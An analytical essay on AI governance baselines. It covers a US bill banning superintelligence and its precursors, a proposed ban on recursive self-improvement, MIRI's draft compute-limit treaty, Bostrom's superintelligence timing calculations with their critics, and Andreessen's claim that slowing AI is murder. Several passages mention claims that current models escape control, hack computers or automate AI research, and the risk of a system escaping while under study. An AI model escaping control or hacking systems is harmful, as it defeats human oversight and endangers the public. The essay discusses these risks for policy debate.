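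So a bill meant to keep the world free of superintelligence would also remove some of what exists in 2026. The two aims conflict because the bill uses two baselines. Its ban on superintelligence starts from the present, when most people would say that no superintelligence exists, while its ban on precursors starts from some earlier time, before models could hack computers or do AI research. In 2023, the people who wanted to go back to before GPT-4 openly chose an earlier baseline too.

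An earlier baseline can be the right one. If today's models do escape control, as the sponsors believe, the fact that they are already in use is no reason to leave them alone. A government that discovers a defect in a car's brakes recalls the cars already on the road. The sponsors could defend the precursor clause this way, but they would have to give up the idea that it only prevents something new and explain what people would lose if the models were withdrawn.

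Casar has mostly stressed how much AI development the bill would leave in place. He told reporters in September that it would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs he hoped AI would bring. According to the summary, the department would also supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities from models and reserve destruction for superintelligence. A company could in principle keep its model after removing the ability to hack, but this may be difficult because finding and fixing a weakness in a program requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting one.

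The sponsors also appeal to a baseline that the companies set themselves. They recall in their announcement that Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say that the bill holds the companies to their word. That is a fair answer to a company that calls the bill a radical break, if the sponsors are right that its models have already gone beyond its control, but a weaker answer to a hospital or a small software firm that uses the models and made no such promise.

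Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the danger seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

### Casar's narrower proposal

In November Casar himself suggested a narrower ban. He posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this one subject should be a priority for the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, he wanted this one to be temporary, lasting until people had better control of the situation.

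This proposal seems easier to reconcile with the present, since customers could go on using today's models for everything except building stronger ones. But it would change how laboratories work. According to Schlangen, the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration.

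Those figures allow a rough estimate of a ban's effect. If the earlier rate is 1, the new rate is 2, and more than half of the increase came from AI's help, then the rate without that help would be between 1 and 1.5, provided that nothing else changed. A strict ban would therefore slow Anthropic's progress by at least a quarter but would not stop it. That is a sharp slowdown from the trend of late 2026, but progress would still be at least as fast as in 2024 and 2025.

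It is hard to say what the ban would cover. A programmer who asks a chatbot to fix an error in training code is using AI to build AI, and so is a company whose agents choose, run and interpret their own experiments. Most people who worry about recursive self-improvement have the second case in mind. When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But as Schlangen noted, "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill, undefined, and the related entry on the bill's list covers any system able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A narrower bill that borrowed this wording would raise the same objection.

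### A treaty that keeps today's models

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would postpone superintelligence until people have developed adequate safeguards, potentially for decades. It starts from the claim in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, and discusses what governments should do even if the chance of extinction were only 10 percent.

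The treaty limits the number of calculations a developer may use in training, so it does not need to define superintelligence or list its signs. A developer can work out this number before training starts, but cannot do the same for a trait such as the ability to deceive.

| Calculations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Allowed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed, with advance notice and monitoring |
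| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of an existing model, because a developer could otherwise keep improving an old one. Anyone who owned chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023, would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

Someone with a hidden cluster just under the limit of 16 H100s could do a modest training run unnoticed, but a prohibited one would take much longer. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 calculations per second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 calculations and two years to reach 10^24.

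People could keep using models trained before the treaty. In this sense the treaty takes the present as its baseline, as did the 2023 letter, which would have left GPT-4 on the market. But the treaty's limit on new training sets a much earlier baseline. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the treaty's maximum. A company could keep offering an existing model of that size, but could not retrain it from scratch if it lost the files.

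The limit is so low because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of calculations. Matthew Barnett estimates that the treaty's maximum of 10^24 calculations would eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. This is probably its most intrusive part, because it is much harder for inspectors to check what a few mathematicians are working on than to count chips in a warehouse.

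A fixed number also changes what people have to prove. A university that stays below 10^22 calculations doesn't have to justify its model, even if the model later proves able to deceive people. A company that wants to go above 10^24 can't get permission by showing that its own model is safe, because governments would first have to change the treaty. Ball would have little reason to call this rule vague, but it would still forbid some harmless models, such as a large one that only forecasts the weather, unless governments made exceptions for them.

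Malo Bourgon, who leads the institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he thinks most of the biggest AI companies are on record as trying to build superintelligence. If so, a treaty that stops them changes their plans, even if it protects what they have already built. The treaty would also protect more the later governments sign it. If they had signed the draft when the institute published it in November 2025, companies would have kept the models they had then. If governments signed it now, companies would also keep the models that Sanders and Casar say can hack into computers and automate AI research. A company that expected governments to sign next year would have a strong reason to finish its biggest training run first.

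## Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty could postpone superintelligence for decades. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, old age and other causes, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the deaths that would occur during a delay as a harm of waiting. He expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted would cure diseases and reverse aging, so someone who waits for a safer version may die before it arrives. He rejects the idea that a world without superintelligence is a safe baseline, because everyone now alive is on course to die in it.

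Nick Bostrom, who devised the reversal test with Toby Ord, now argues that even a large chance of human extinction may be worth taking for people alive today. This is unexpected from him, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that superintelligent AI could end humanity. He hasn't withdrawn that warning, though Futurism's *Matrix Math* treated the new paper as a change of position.

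### Roulette and surgery

In 2023 Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argued in the magazine Nautilus that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette. Someone who declines to pull the trigger in roulette is unharmed, so the comparison assumes that not building superintelligence is safe.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, she can expect to live for several more months. She may die on the operating table, but if the operation works, she gains many years in better health. Because declining surgery is also dangerous, it can be sensible for her to accept a risk of death that would be mad in Russian roulette. She also has to decide when to have the operation, which depends partly on whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

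Bostrom's surgery comparison assumes a heart patient who has only months to live without the operation. The average person in his calculations has 40 years left, and so can wait quite a long time for a better surgeon.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 more years to live, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that constant rate, a person would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

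Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 percent.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate m, life expectancy is 1/m, so launching is better if (1 − x) × q1/m1 is more than q0/m0. That gives:

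x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If medicine improved only a little, so that people had 60 years left to live instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to two thirds.

### Launching now or ten years later

Most people who want to stop AI development are not asking for a permanent halt. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a pause of at least six months, and the Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting its prohibition. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually.

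Suppose that ten years of safety research would bring the risk down to 10 percent. Bostrom's assumptions, including a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, then give the value of waiting:

1. The share of people still alive after ten years is e^(−10/40), or about 0.779, so 22 percent die during the wait.
2. The average person lives 40 × (1 − 0.779), or about 8.8 years, during the wait.
3. The launch adds an average of 0.779 × 0.9 × 1,400, or about 981 years.
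4. The total is about 990 years.

Launching now is better than waiting ten years only if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 990, so today's risk, x, must be below about 29 percent. For someone who puts the risk at 50 percent, waiting gives 990 years, launching now gives 700 and never launching gives 40. This person should prefer the delay to launching now, and launching now to a permanent ban.

The 97 percent figure also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Economists often discount later years, and Bostrom tries an annual rate of 3 percent. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth 1/(1/40 + 0.03), or about 18 discounted years, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33. The longer life is 35 times as long but worth less than twice as much, so the threshold for launching rather than never launching falls to about 44 percent.

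| Assumption about life after the launch | Now beats never if today's risk is below | Now beats waiting ten years if today's risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 97% | 29% |
| 60 more years | 33% | 15% |
| 1,400 more years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 24% |

The risk thresholds below which launching now is better than waiting are probably still too high. At a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, about 200 million people would die annually, more than three times the real number, because most people die old and the model spreads their deaths evenly over time. At the real rate, 7 or 8 percent of people would die during a ten-year wait instead of 22 percent, and launching now would be better only if today's risk were below about 16 percent.

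The answer also depends heavily on age. For an 80-year-old with about nine years to live, launching now is better than waiting if the risk is below roughly 70 percent. For a healthy 20-year-old, who is very likely to survive the ten-year wait, the threshold is about 10 percent, barely above the risk after waiting. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch, and adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor launching sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

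### The best moment to launch

In Bostrom's own timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and the launch can happen at any time. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the gain from that year's safety work exceeds the loss from that year's deaths. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the gain and loss are about equal when the risk reaches about 19 percent. Another year would then cut the risk by roughly 1.9 points, but 2.5 percent of people would die that year, each of whom had an 81 percent chance of the long life, which is a loss of about 2 points.

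Here are some of the best waiting times that the paper gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 50%, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Slow progress on safety can be a reason to launch earlier, because waiting then reduces the risk only a little. This can hold even when the risk is 50 percent, because the argument counts only people alive today, who will die anyway if they wait too long. Discounting the future usually makes waiting more attractive. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favor an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life soon.

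Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom also accounts for this caution, which lengthens the waits somewhat. For example, the best time to launch moves from immediately to 4.4 years from now if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, life after the launch is twice as good, and later years are discounted at 3 percent.

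### Fast, then a brief pause

A more detailed version separates the time before developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the time between building it and releasing it. Bostrom thinks researchers would learn the most about safety once they could study the real system. He supposes that the risk would then fall at a rate of 70 percent a year for a few months, 25 percent a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that.

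If AGI is five years away and the risk, now 50 percent, falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. If developers could also choose when to build AGI, they should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on his guess that safety work is most productive at the end. His model also assumes that all the danger comes at the moment of release, so it leaves out the risk that a system escapes while researchers are studying it.

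Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early might discredit later calls for one, and an exemption for national security might move AI work into the military. He finds a pause more attractive if the leading developer uses its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thought the lead was a few months at most. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

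### An average that hides who dies

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where he replied to several critics. One reader pointed to a footnote where he says that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies at the launch. Killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42. This is an improvement under the simple model, though almost everyone would find it horrible.

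Bostrom answered that the model can be used only to calculate when life expectancy goes up, not to determine what is "acceptable", and that it doesn't account for how the years of life are distributed. He also thought that actively killing people might differ morally from letting technology advance. This distinction between causing and allowing deaths also bears on Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder.

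Bostrom's later models lower the threshold but don't remove the problem. With 3 percent discounting, they would still justify killing 40 percent of people to give the rest 1,400 years, if the alternative was never to launch. The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is arguably worse than such a trade, because even if only 3 percent of people survived, they could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed gamble would leave nobody.

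### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. In the comments he wrote that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament", to examine separately before combining it with others. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the paper's reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble the species on a slim chance of immortality. In the simple model a 4 percent chance would have been enough, and humanity would probably have died out by now.

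Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that seems right. A government that spends little on the year 2300 may still be unwilling to risk there being no people alive then.

Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results a lot. Another reader reran Bostrom's timing model with people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an extinction risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

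Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, asked how much risk humanity as a whole could reasonably accept, and was surprised at how easily "a few percent" could be a rational gamble. The gap between that figure and Bostrom's 97 percent comes largely from the baseline. An individual in Bostrom's model has a 2.5 percent chance of dying every year without superintelligence, while humanity's yearly chance of going extinct from other causes is presumably much lower.

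If we count only humanity's survival, and assume that the risk of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1 percent a year and that the AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, it is best to wait until the AI risk is just under 1 percent. Scott Alexander's guess about the other causes is much gloomier. Taken as even odds of disaster within a century, it raises the threshold to about 6 percent. So someone can agree with Bostrom that the baseline is unsafe and still want to wait far longer than he calculates.

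### Whether the treatment would work

The 1,400-year life expectancy is a guess, since no doctor has ever reversed aging in a person. Bostrom called the number conservative in the paper, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. In the comments he admitted he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of risk. With discounting, the exact number matters little compared with whether medicine could slow aging at all. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, even an endless life would raise the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching only from 44 to about 45 percent.

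Bostrom's average assumes that everybody benefits from the treatment, although he does discuss how an early launch would affect rich and poor people differently. One reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires benefited. Humanity's average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and launching would be better than never launching only if the risk of extinction were below about 1 in 80,000.

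Medicine could also improve without superintelligence, which would make the baseline safer and lengthen the best pause. In Bostrom's model, if AGI were available today with a 50 percent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate. If other medical advances had already cut death rates to the level he expects after a successful launch, it would be 6.3 years, or about 15 years at a lower discount rate.

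A critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are, and another objected that more limited AI tools might bring many of the same benefits. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said it had been slow so far. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason to pause as late as possible. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to pause today's medical AI too, but it is weaker against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, which would let people keep using existing models to look for treatments.

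### Who decides on the operation

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that Bostrom's paper doesn't address consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but anyone who launched superintelligence would be deciding for everybody. Häggström accepted that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and instead wanted the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

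He also doubted that Bostrom had captured what people want. He thought that ordinary people, asked what chance of extinction they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would be more likely to call the question absurd than to name a percentage. People care about their descendants and humanity's survival, not only their own lifespans. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, and suggests that love for grandchildren, which favors waiting, may roughly cancel out love for aging parents, which favors hurrying. This comparison leaves out descendants who are not yet born.

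Häggström feared that politicians and company leaders would take the calculations literally, while Bostrom could always answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar prediction on LessWrong, and Bostrom called it "plausible". Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced the paper's abstract, which mentions "a person-affecting stance" without explaining that this stance leaves out future generations.

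On consent, Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the risks can help her make it. That is true, but it supports launching less than the surgery comparison might suggest. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's permission. So even if we accept that the patient is dying, the surgeon has to persuade her, much as the Statement on Superintelligence would require builders to win strong public support before going ahead.

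## Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called a death that an AI could have prevented "a form of murder" if somebody had prevented the AI from existing. Bostrom had counted the deaths that would occur during a delay, but did not call anyone a killer for causing it.

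Andreessen helped create one of the first popular web browsers and later co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He published the manifesto on October 16, 2023. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him, and that he was due to attend Schumer's forum on AI eight days later. Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI might end.

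The manifesto describes markets and technology as a machine that "spirals continuously upward". If that trend is the baseline, AI arrives unless somebody interferes, so restricting it counts as an intervention. Opponents take the absence of the new system as the baseline, so they see building it as the intervention and objecting to it as asking for things to be left alone. Andreessen's language sometimes fits the opponents' baseline better, as when he praises "rebelling against the status quo" as part of the adventure of building.

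The word "murder" also implies that delaying AI kills people, rather than just failing to save them. Delaying a cure might be like poisoning a stranger, or like not giving to a famine appeal, and philosophers have argued for decades about how much that difference matters.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think that harming someone is harder to justify than failing to help them. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, noted that most of us let people in poor countries starve to death. She thought there was something wrong with us for that, but that it would be nonsense to equate it with sending them poisoned food. She explained the difference by saying that we have negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them, and that the negative duties are generally stricter. A doctor may let one patient die to give a scarce drug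 to five others, but may not kill a patient to make a serum for the five.

Foot also held that letting someone die can be murder. A father who starves his child is as guilty as one who uses poison, because he has a strict duty to feed the child. On this view, a slowdown could be murder even if it merely withholds help, but Andreessen would have to show that somebody owes patients the AI that might cure them.

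Warren Quinn, another defender of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, thought that doing harm requires a stronger reason than allowing it, but that the distinction doesn't determine how bad unjustified harm is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives his example: the police need less justification than a neighbor to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbor's. Similarly, someone who lets people die for no good reason may deserve as much blame as a killer.

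Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tried to define exactly when a person does harm. A snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In one case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late. If he drives on, he allows Victor to die, and most people would excuse him. In another, the boulder blocks Bob's road, and he pushes it down a slope onto Victor. He kills Victor, and most people think he may not do so even to save himself.

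Woollard holds that a person does harm if and only if a fact about their behavior is part of the sequence of events that leads to the harm. If every relevant fact about their behavior is only a background condition, they merely allow the harm. Bob's push is part of the sequence that kills Victor, while his failure to move his car is a background condition, like the absence of a wall.

Ownership matters when somebody removes a barrier. If Bob drives his own car out of the boulder's path, he only withdraws his help, but if the car is Victor's, Bob does harm by moving it. Woollard thinks this is right because the distinction protects what belongs to each of us. Other people may not damage my body for their own purposes, but I don't have to let them use it whenever they need it more than I do.

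### Philosophers who think the distinction doesn't matter

Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, imagined a vehicle that rolls over a cliff. John might have pushed it, kicked away a rock that would have stopped it, or failed to put a rock in its path. Bennett classified these by how many of the ways John could have moved would have led to the crash. If only a few would have, as with the push and the kick, John's role is positive. If nearly all would have, as when he fails to put the rock in place, his role is negative. Bennett called this distinction "obviously without moral significance", because John is no less to blame if most of his alternatives would have had the same result. He then argued that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral significance either.

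Shelly Kagan criticized a common test for telling killing from letting die, which is whether the death would have happened if the person had never existed. Suppose a king refuses to feed his brother, who starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so by this test the king killed him, although he only let him die. Kagan argued that repairs to the test either leave such mistakes or erase the distinction between killing and letting die. But he also found a flaw in a popular argument for his own side, by James Rachels. Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin with a man who finds his cousin drowning and happily watches, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan replied that a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases can still make a large difference in another.

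Without the distinction between killing and letting die, Andreessen can count a death from delay as heavily as a death that AI causes. But this argument would condemn much more than slowing AI. Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, accepted that letting people die of hunger is as bad as killing them, and most people who could give more to famine relief don't. By that standard, an investor who backs a video game instead of buying malaria nets does something seriously wrong. The deaths that AI might cause would also count in full. "Any deceleration" would then be wrong only if it led to more deaths than it prevented, which is the kind of calculation Bostrom attempted.

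### A firm that never builds and a firm that kills

Suppose a firm could build a system that cures a common cancer, but decides to make advertising software instead. On Foot's, Quinn's and Woollard's accounts, it allows the cancer deaths. Requiring the firm to build the system would mean requiring it to use its own staff, money and computers for other people's benefit. Woollard thinks morality can require some of that, including large sacrifices in an emergency right in front of us, but not so much that nothing really belongs to us. Andreessen believes that free markets should direct investment, so he could hardly consider the firm guilty of murder. Yet his phrase "any deceleration" would cover a firm that slowed down voluntarily.

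If a firm builds a system meant to cure cancer and the system kills people, the firm has done harm despite its good intentions. Bob also had a good reason for pushing the boulder. Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Foot thought the hospital should not make the gas, even though it would save more people than it killed and would not intend the sixth patient's death.

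AI developers sometimes answer that a rival would have built the same system anyway. Frances Howard-Snyder, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, imagines an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death while a colleague stands ready to do it if he doesn't. The prisoner would have died the same way without the officer, but the officer still killed him. Similarly, a firm can argue that stopping would do no good because a rival would build the system, but this doesn't show that the firm merely allowed the harm.

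These judgments cover harm that has happened, but a firm that trains a risky system has so far only exposed people to a chance of harm. A rule against ever exposing people to risk would forbid driving. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that nearly everything we do will have some harmful effect in the distant future, so a strong rule against doing harm seems to require us to do as little as possible. People who use the distinction between doing and allowing harm against AI builders need to explain why the risk from AI is too large or too unfair to accept, not just point out that building AI is an action.

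### A government that prevents a rescue

Andreessen wrote about an AI that somebody "prevented from existing", which best describes a government that stops a firm willing to build it. Such a case is harder to classify. A legislature that bans a system doesn't give anybody cancer, but it does more than fail to help, since it stops someone else from helping. By Bennett's test the legislature's role is positive, because very few of the things legislators could do on a given day would produce a ban.

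Foot's categories don't settle whether slowing AI does harm or allows it. She counted sustaining a harmful sequence as doing harm and removing an obstacle to one as allowing harm, and a ban on a cure could be either. Woollard objected that Foot never explained how to tell the two apart.

Jeff McMahan discusses this kind of case in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993). In one example, a person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has placed a net below. If an enemy pulls the net away, he kills the person. But if I phone my accountant to stop him from mistakenly sending a tenth of my income to a starving village, I only let the villagers die. McMahan concluded that someone who withdraws aid allows harm if they provided the aid themselves and it either needs more from them or is not yet working. Otherwise they do harm.

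Under McMahan's rule, the fact that aid has not yet started to work excuses only the person who provides it. A government that bans a firm's system did not provide the aid, so it lacks the excuse I have when I stop my accountant. It is more like a stranger who blocks my transfer after I decide to make it. But McMahan's rule is about removing protection, and there is none to remove before someone has built the system.

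Matthew Hanser puts preventing a rescue in a category of its own. He thinks it is normally no worse than allowing harm, but that it is worse if the resources needed for the rescue don't belong to the person who prevents it. Woollard adds in a note that a third party's resources can count as the victim's if their owner means the victim to use them. Applied to AI, the three accounts give roughly these results:

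| What the government does | McMahan | Hanser | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down a firm's system that is keeping patients alive | Does harm | Worse than allowing harm | Does harm, since the firm meant the patients to have it |
| Blocks the release of a finished system | Does harm | Worse than allowing harm | Probably does harm, if the firm meant it for these patients |
| Forbids a firm to build the system | Unclear, as no protection exists yet | Worse than allowing harm | Closer to allowing harm, as there is nothing yet for patients to have |

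Most of these results favor Andreessen more than his opponents might expect. The government also can't rebut the charge of killing by saying that the firm chose to obey. Woollard points out that we say Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, although a subordinate held the axe, because he acted on Elizabeth's order.

Whether a rescue has already begun matters a great deal to Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder. Ordering hospitals to switch off a diagnostic tool they use every day would interrupt a rescue. The 2023 pause letter and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would leave existing models in use. They would mainly prevent new systems from being built, and nobody can identify the patients those systems would help.

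It matters even more whether the rescue endangers other people. If an inspector stops Foot's hospital from making the gas, the five patients it could have saved will die. But the inspector has not murdered them, because they had no right to be saved by killing the sixth. An inspector who acts on an imaginary leak can't use that defense. So the case for restricting superintelligence depends on the danger being real, while a restriction on a harmless medical tool could deserve much of Andreessen's anger, even though it would not be murder.

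### Patients who die waiting for a drug

Governments have prevented rescues in this way for decades by making drug companies wait for approval. The victims of a bad drug may be easy to see. Doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide because the birth defects it caused were normally so rare. When a regulator approves a good drug late, patients die of their disease in the meantime, and their families may never learn that a treatment was awaiting approval. An official who approves a bad drug can expect a public inquiry, but few people will blame one who delays a good drug. This fits the finding that omission bias is stronger for blame than for decisions.

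The contrast isn't perfect. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack, but heart attacks are so common that no one could tell which patients it had killed. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial showed the risk. The victims of delay can sometimes make themselves visible. In 1988 AIDS activists blockaded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and over the next few years the agency created quicker routes to approval.

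In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster drug reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They gave about 56,000 years of life as an extreme upper bound on the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

This is good evidence that delay leads to deaths, but Philipson and colleagues did not count how many patients lived longer. They estimated economic gains of $14 to $31 billion and converted them to years of life, at what works out to $100,000 per year. By this method, a popular hay fever pill would count as saving lives. The total also includes $7 to $11 billion in profit for producers. If we use only the $7 to $20 billion that went to consumers, the gain falls to between 70,000 and 200,000 years of life, and the lower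 end is not far above the loss they estimated. The estimated loss also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

The estimate compares fast reviews with slow ones, so it isn't evidence that patients would be better off with no reviews. In AI policy, the equivalent of a fast review would be a well-staffed regulator that decides quickly, and Andreessen would presumably count that as deceleration too.

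American courts have considered whether blocking an unapproved drug is a wrongful interference with rescue. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a group acting for terminally ill patients claimed a constitutional right to drugs that had passed only the first stage of human trials. It relied partly on an old rule that makes a person liable for intentionally preventing someone from giving necessary aid. A federal appeals court rejected the claim 8 to 2. The majority reasoned that nobody had shown the drugs to be safe, let alone necessary to prolong life.

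By that reasoning, Andreessen's charge is weakest for systems that nobody has built, because there is even less evidence that they would save anyone. A delayed drug already exists, and trials can show how many deaths it prevents. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it, but people who fear superintelligence expect it to kill people who never used it, with no chance of a recall. The drug precedent supports Andreessen best where AI is most like a drug, for example if officials delayed a tested program that finds tumors in scans.

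### Why both sides can claim to be passive

Frances Kamm argues that to tell doing from allowing, we should usually compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. Not intervening means not building for a firm, and not passing a ban for a legislature. Each side in the AI dispute applies this test to its opponent. Pause advocates are right that a firm whose system kills people has done harm, and Andreessen is right that a government that blocks a cure has also done something. It is a mistake to treat either the firm or the government as part of the background.

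The best argument for Andreessen here comes from Foot, who wrote that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to prevent others from injuring them. If a ban injures patients, perhaps a legislature should not impose one even to stop a firm from killing people. But a government has a stronger duty than a private citizen to protect people from being killed, and patients are not injured when they lose help that would have put others in mortal danger. This reply again requires evidence of the danger.

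The answer can depend on whom we see as acting, even if everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose an ambulance is carrying a patient who will certainly die without treatment, but its brakes might fail on a crowded street and kill 50 people. A police officer can stop it. If all deaths count equally, she should stop it when the risk of brake failure is above 2 percent. Now suppose a death someone causes counts five times as much as a death someone allows, though defenders of this distinction rarely reduce it to a multiplier. If we see the driver as the one who acts, the 50 deaths count five times, and the officer should stop the ambulance at any risk above 0.4 percent. If we see the officer as the one who acts, the patient's death counts five times, and she should stop it only if the risk is above 10 percent.

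McMahan, who did much to clarify the distinction between doing and allowing, doubted that how a person acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole human life. People may also apply the distinction less neutrally than they think. Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2008) found that moral judgments affect whether people describe behavior as doing or allowing. If so, people who already think a pause on AI is wrong are more likely to see it as killing patients, while those who think building AI is reckless are more likely to see a pause as leaving things alone.

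## Two lawsuits of 2026 and the baseline for harm

Judging whether building AI or slowing it does more harm requires a baseline to measure harm against. In autumn 2026, two groups went to American courts with nearly opposite baselines. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies for agreeing to slow down. In November, four nonprofits asked a judge to stop five companies from building stronger systems.

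### Subscribers who want the pace that competition would bring

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading AI companies to slow down together so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably in public the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in Northern California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the executives made an illegal agreement between competitors, and that progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" gives subscribers less for their money.

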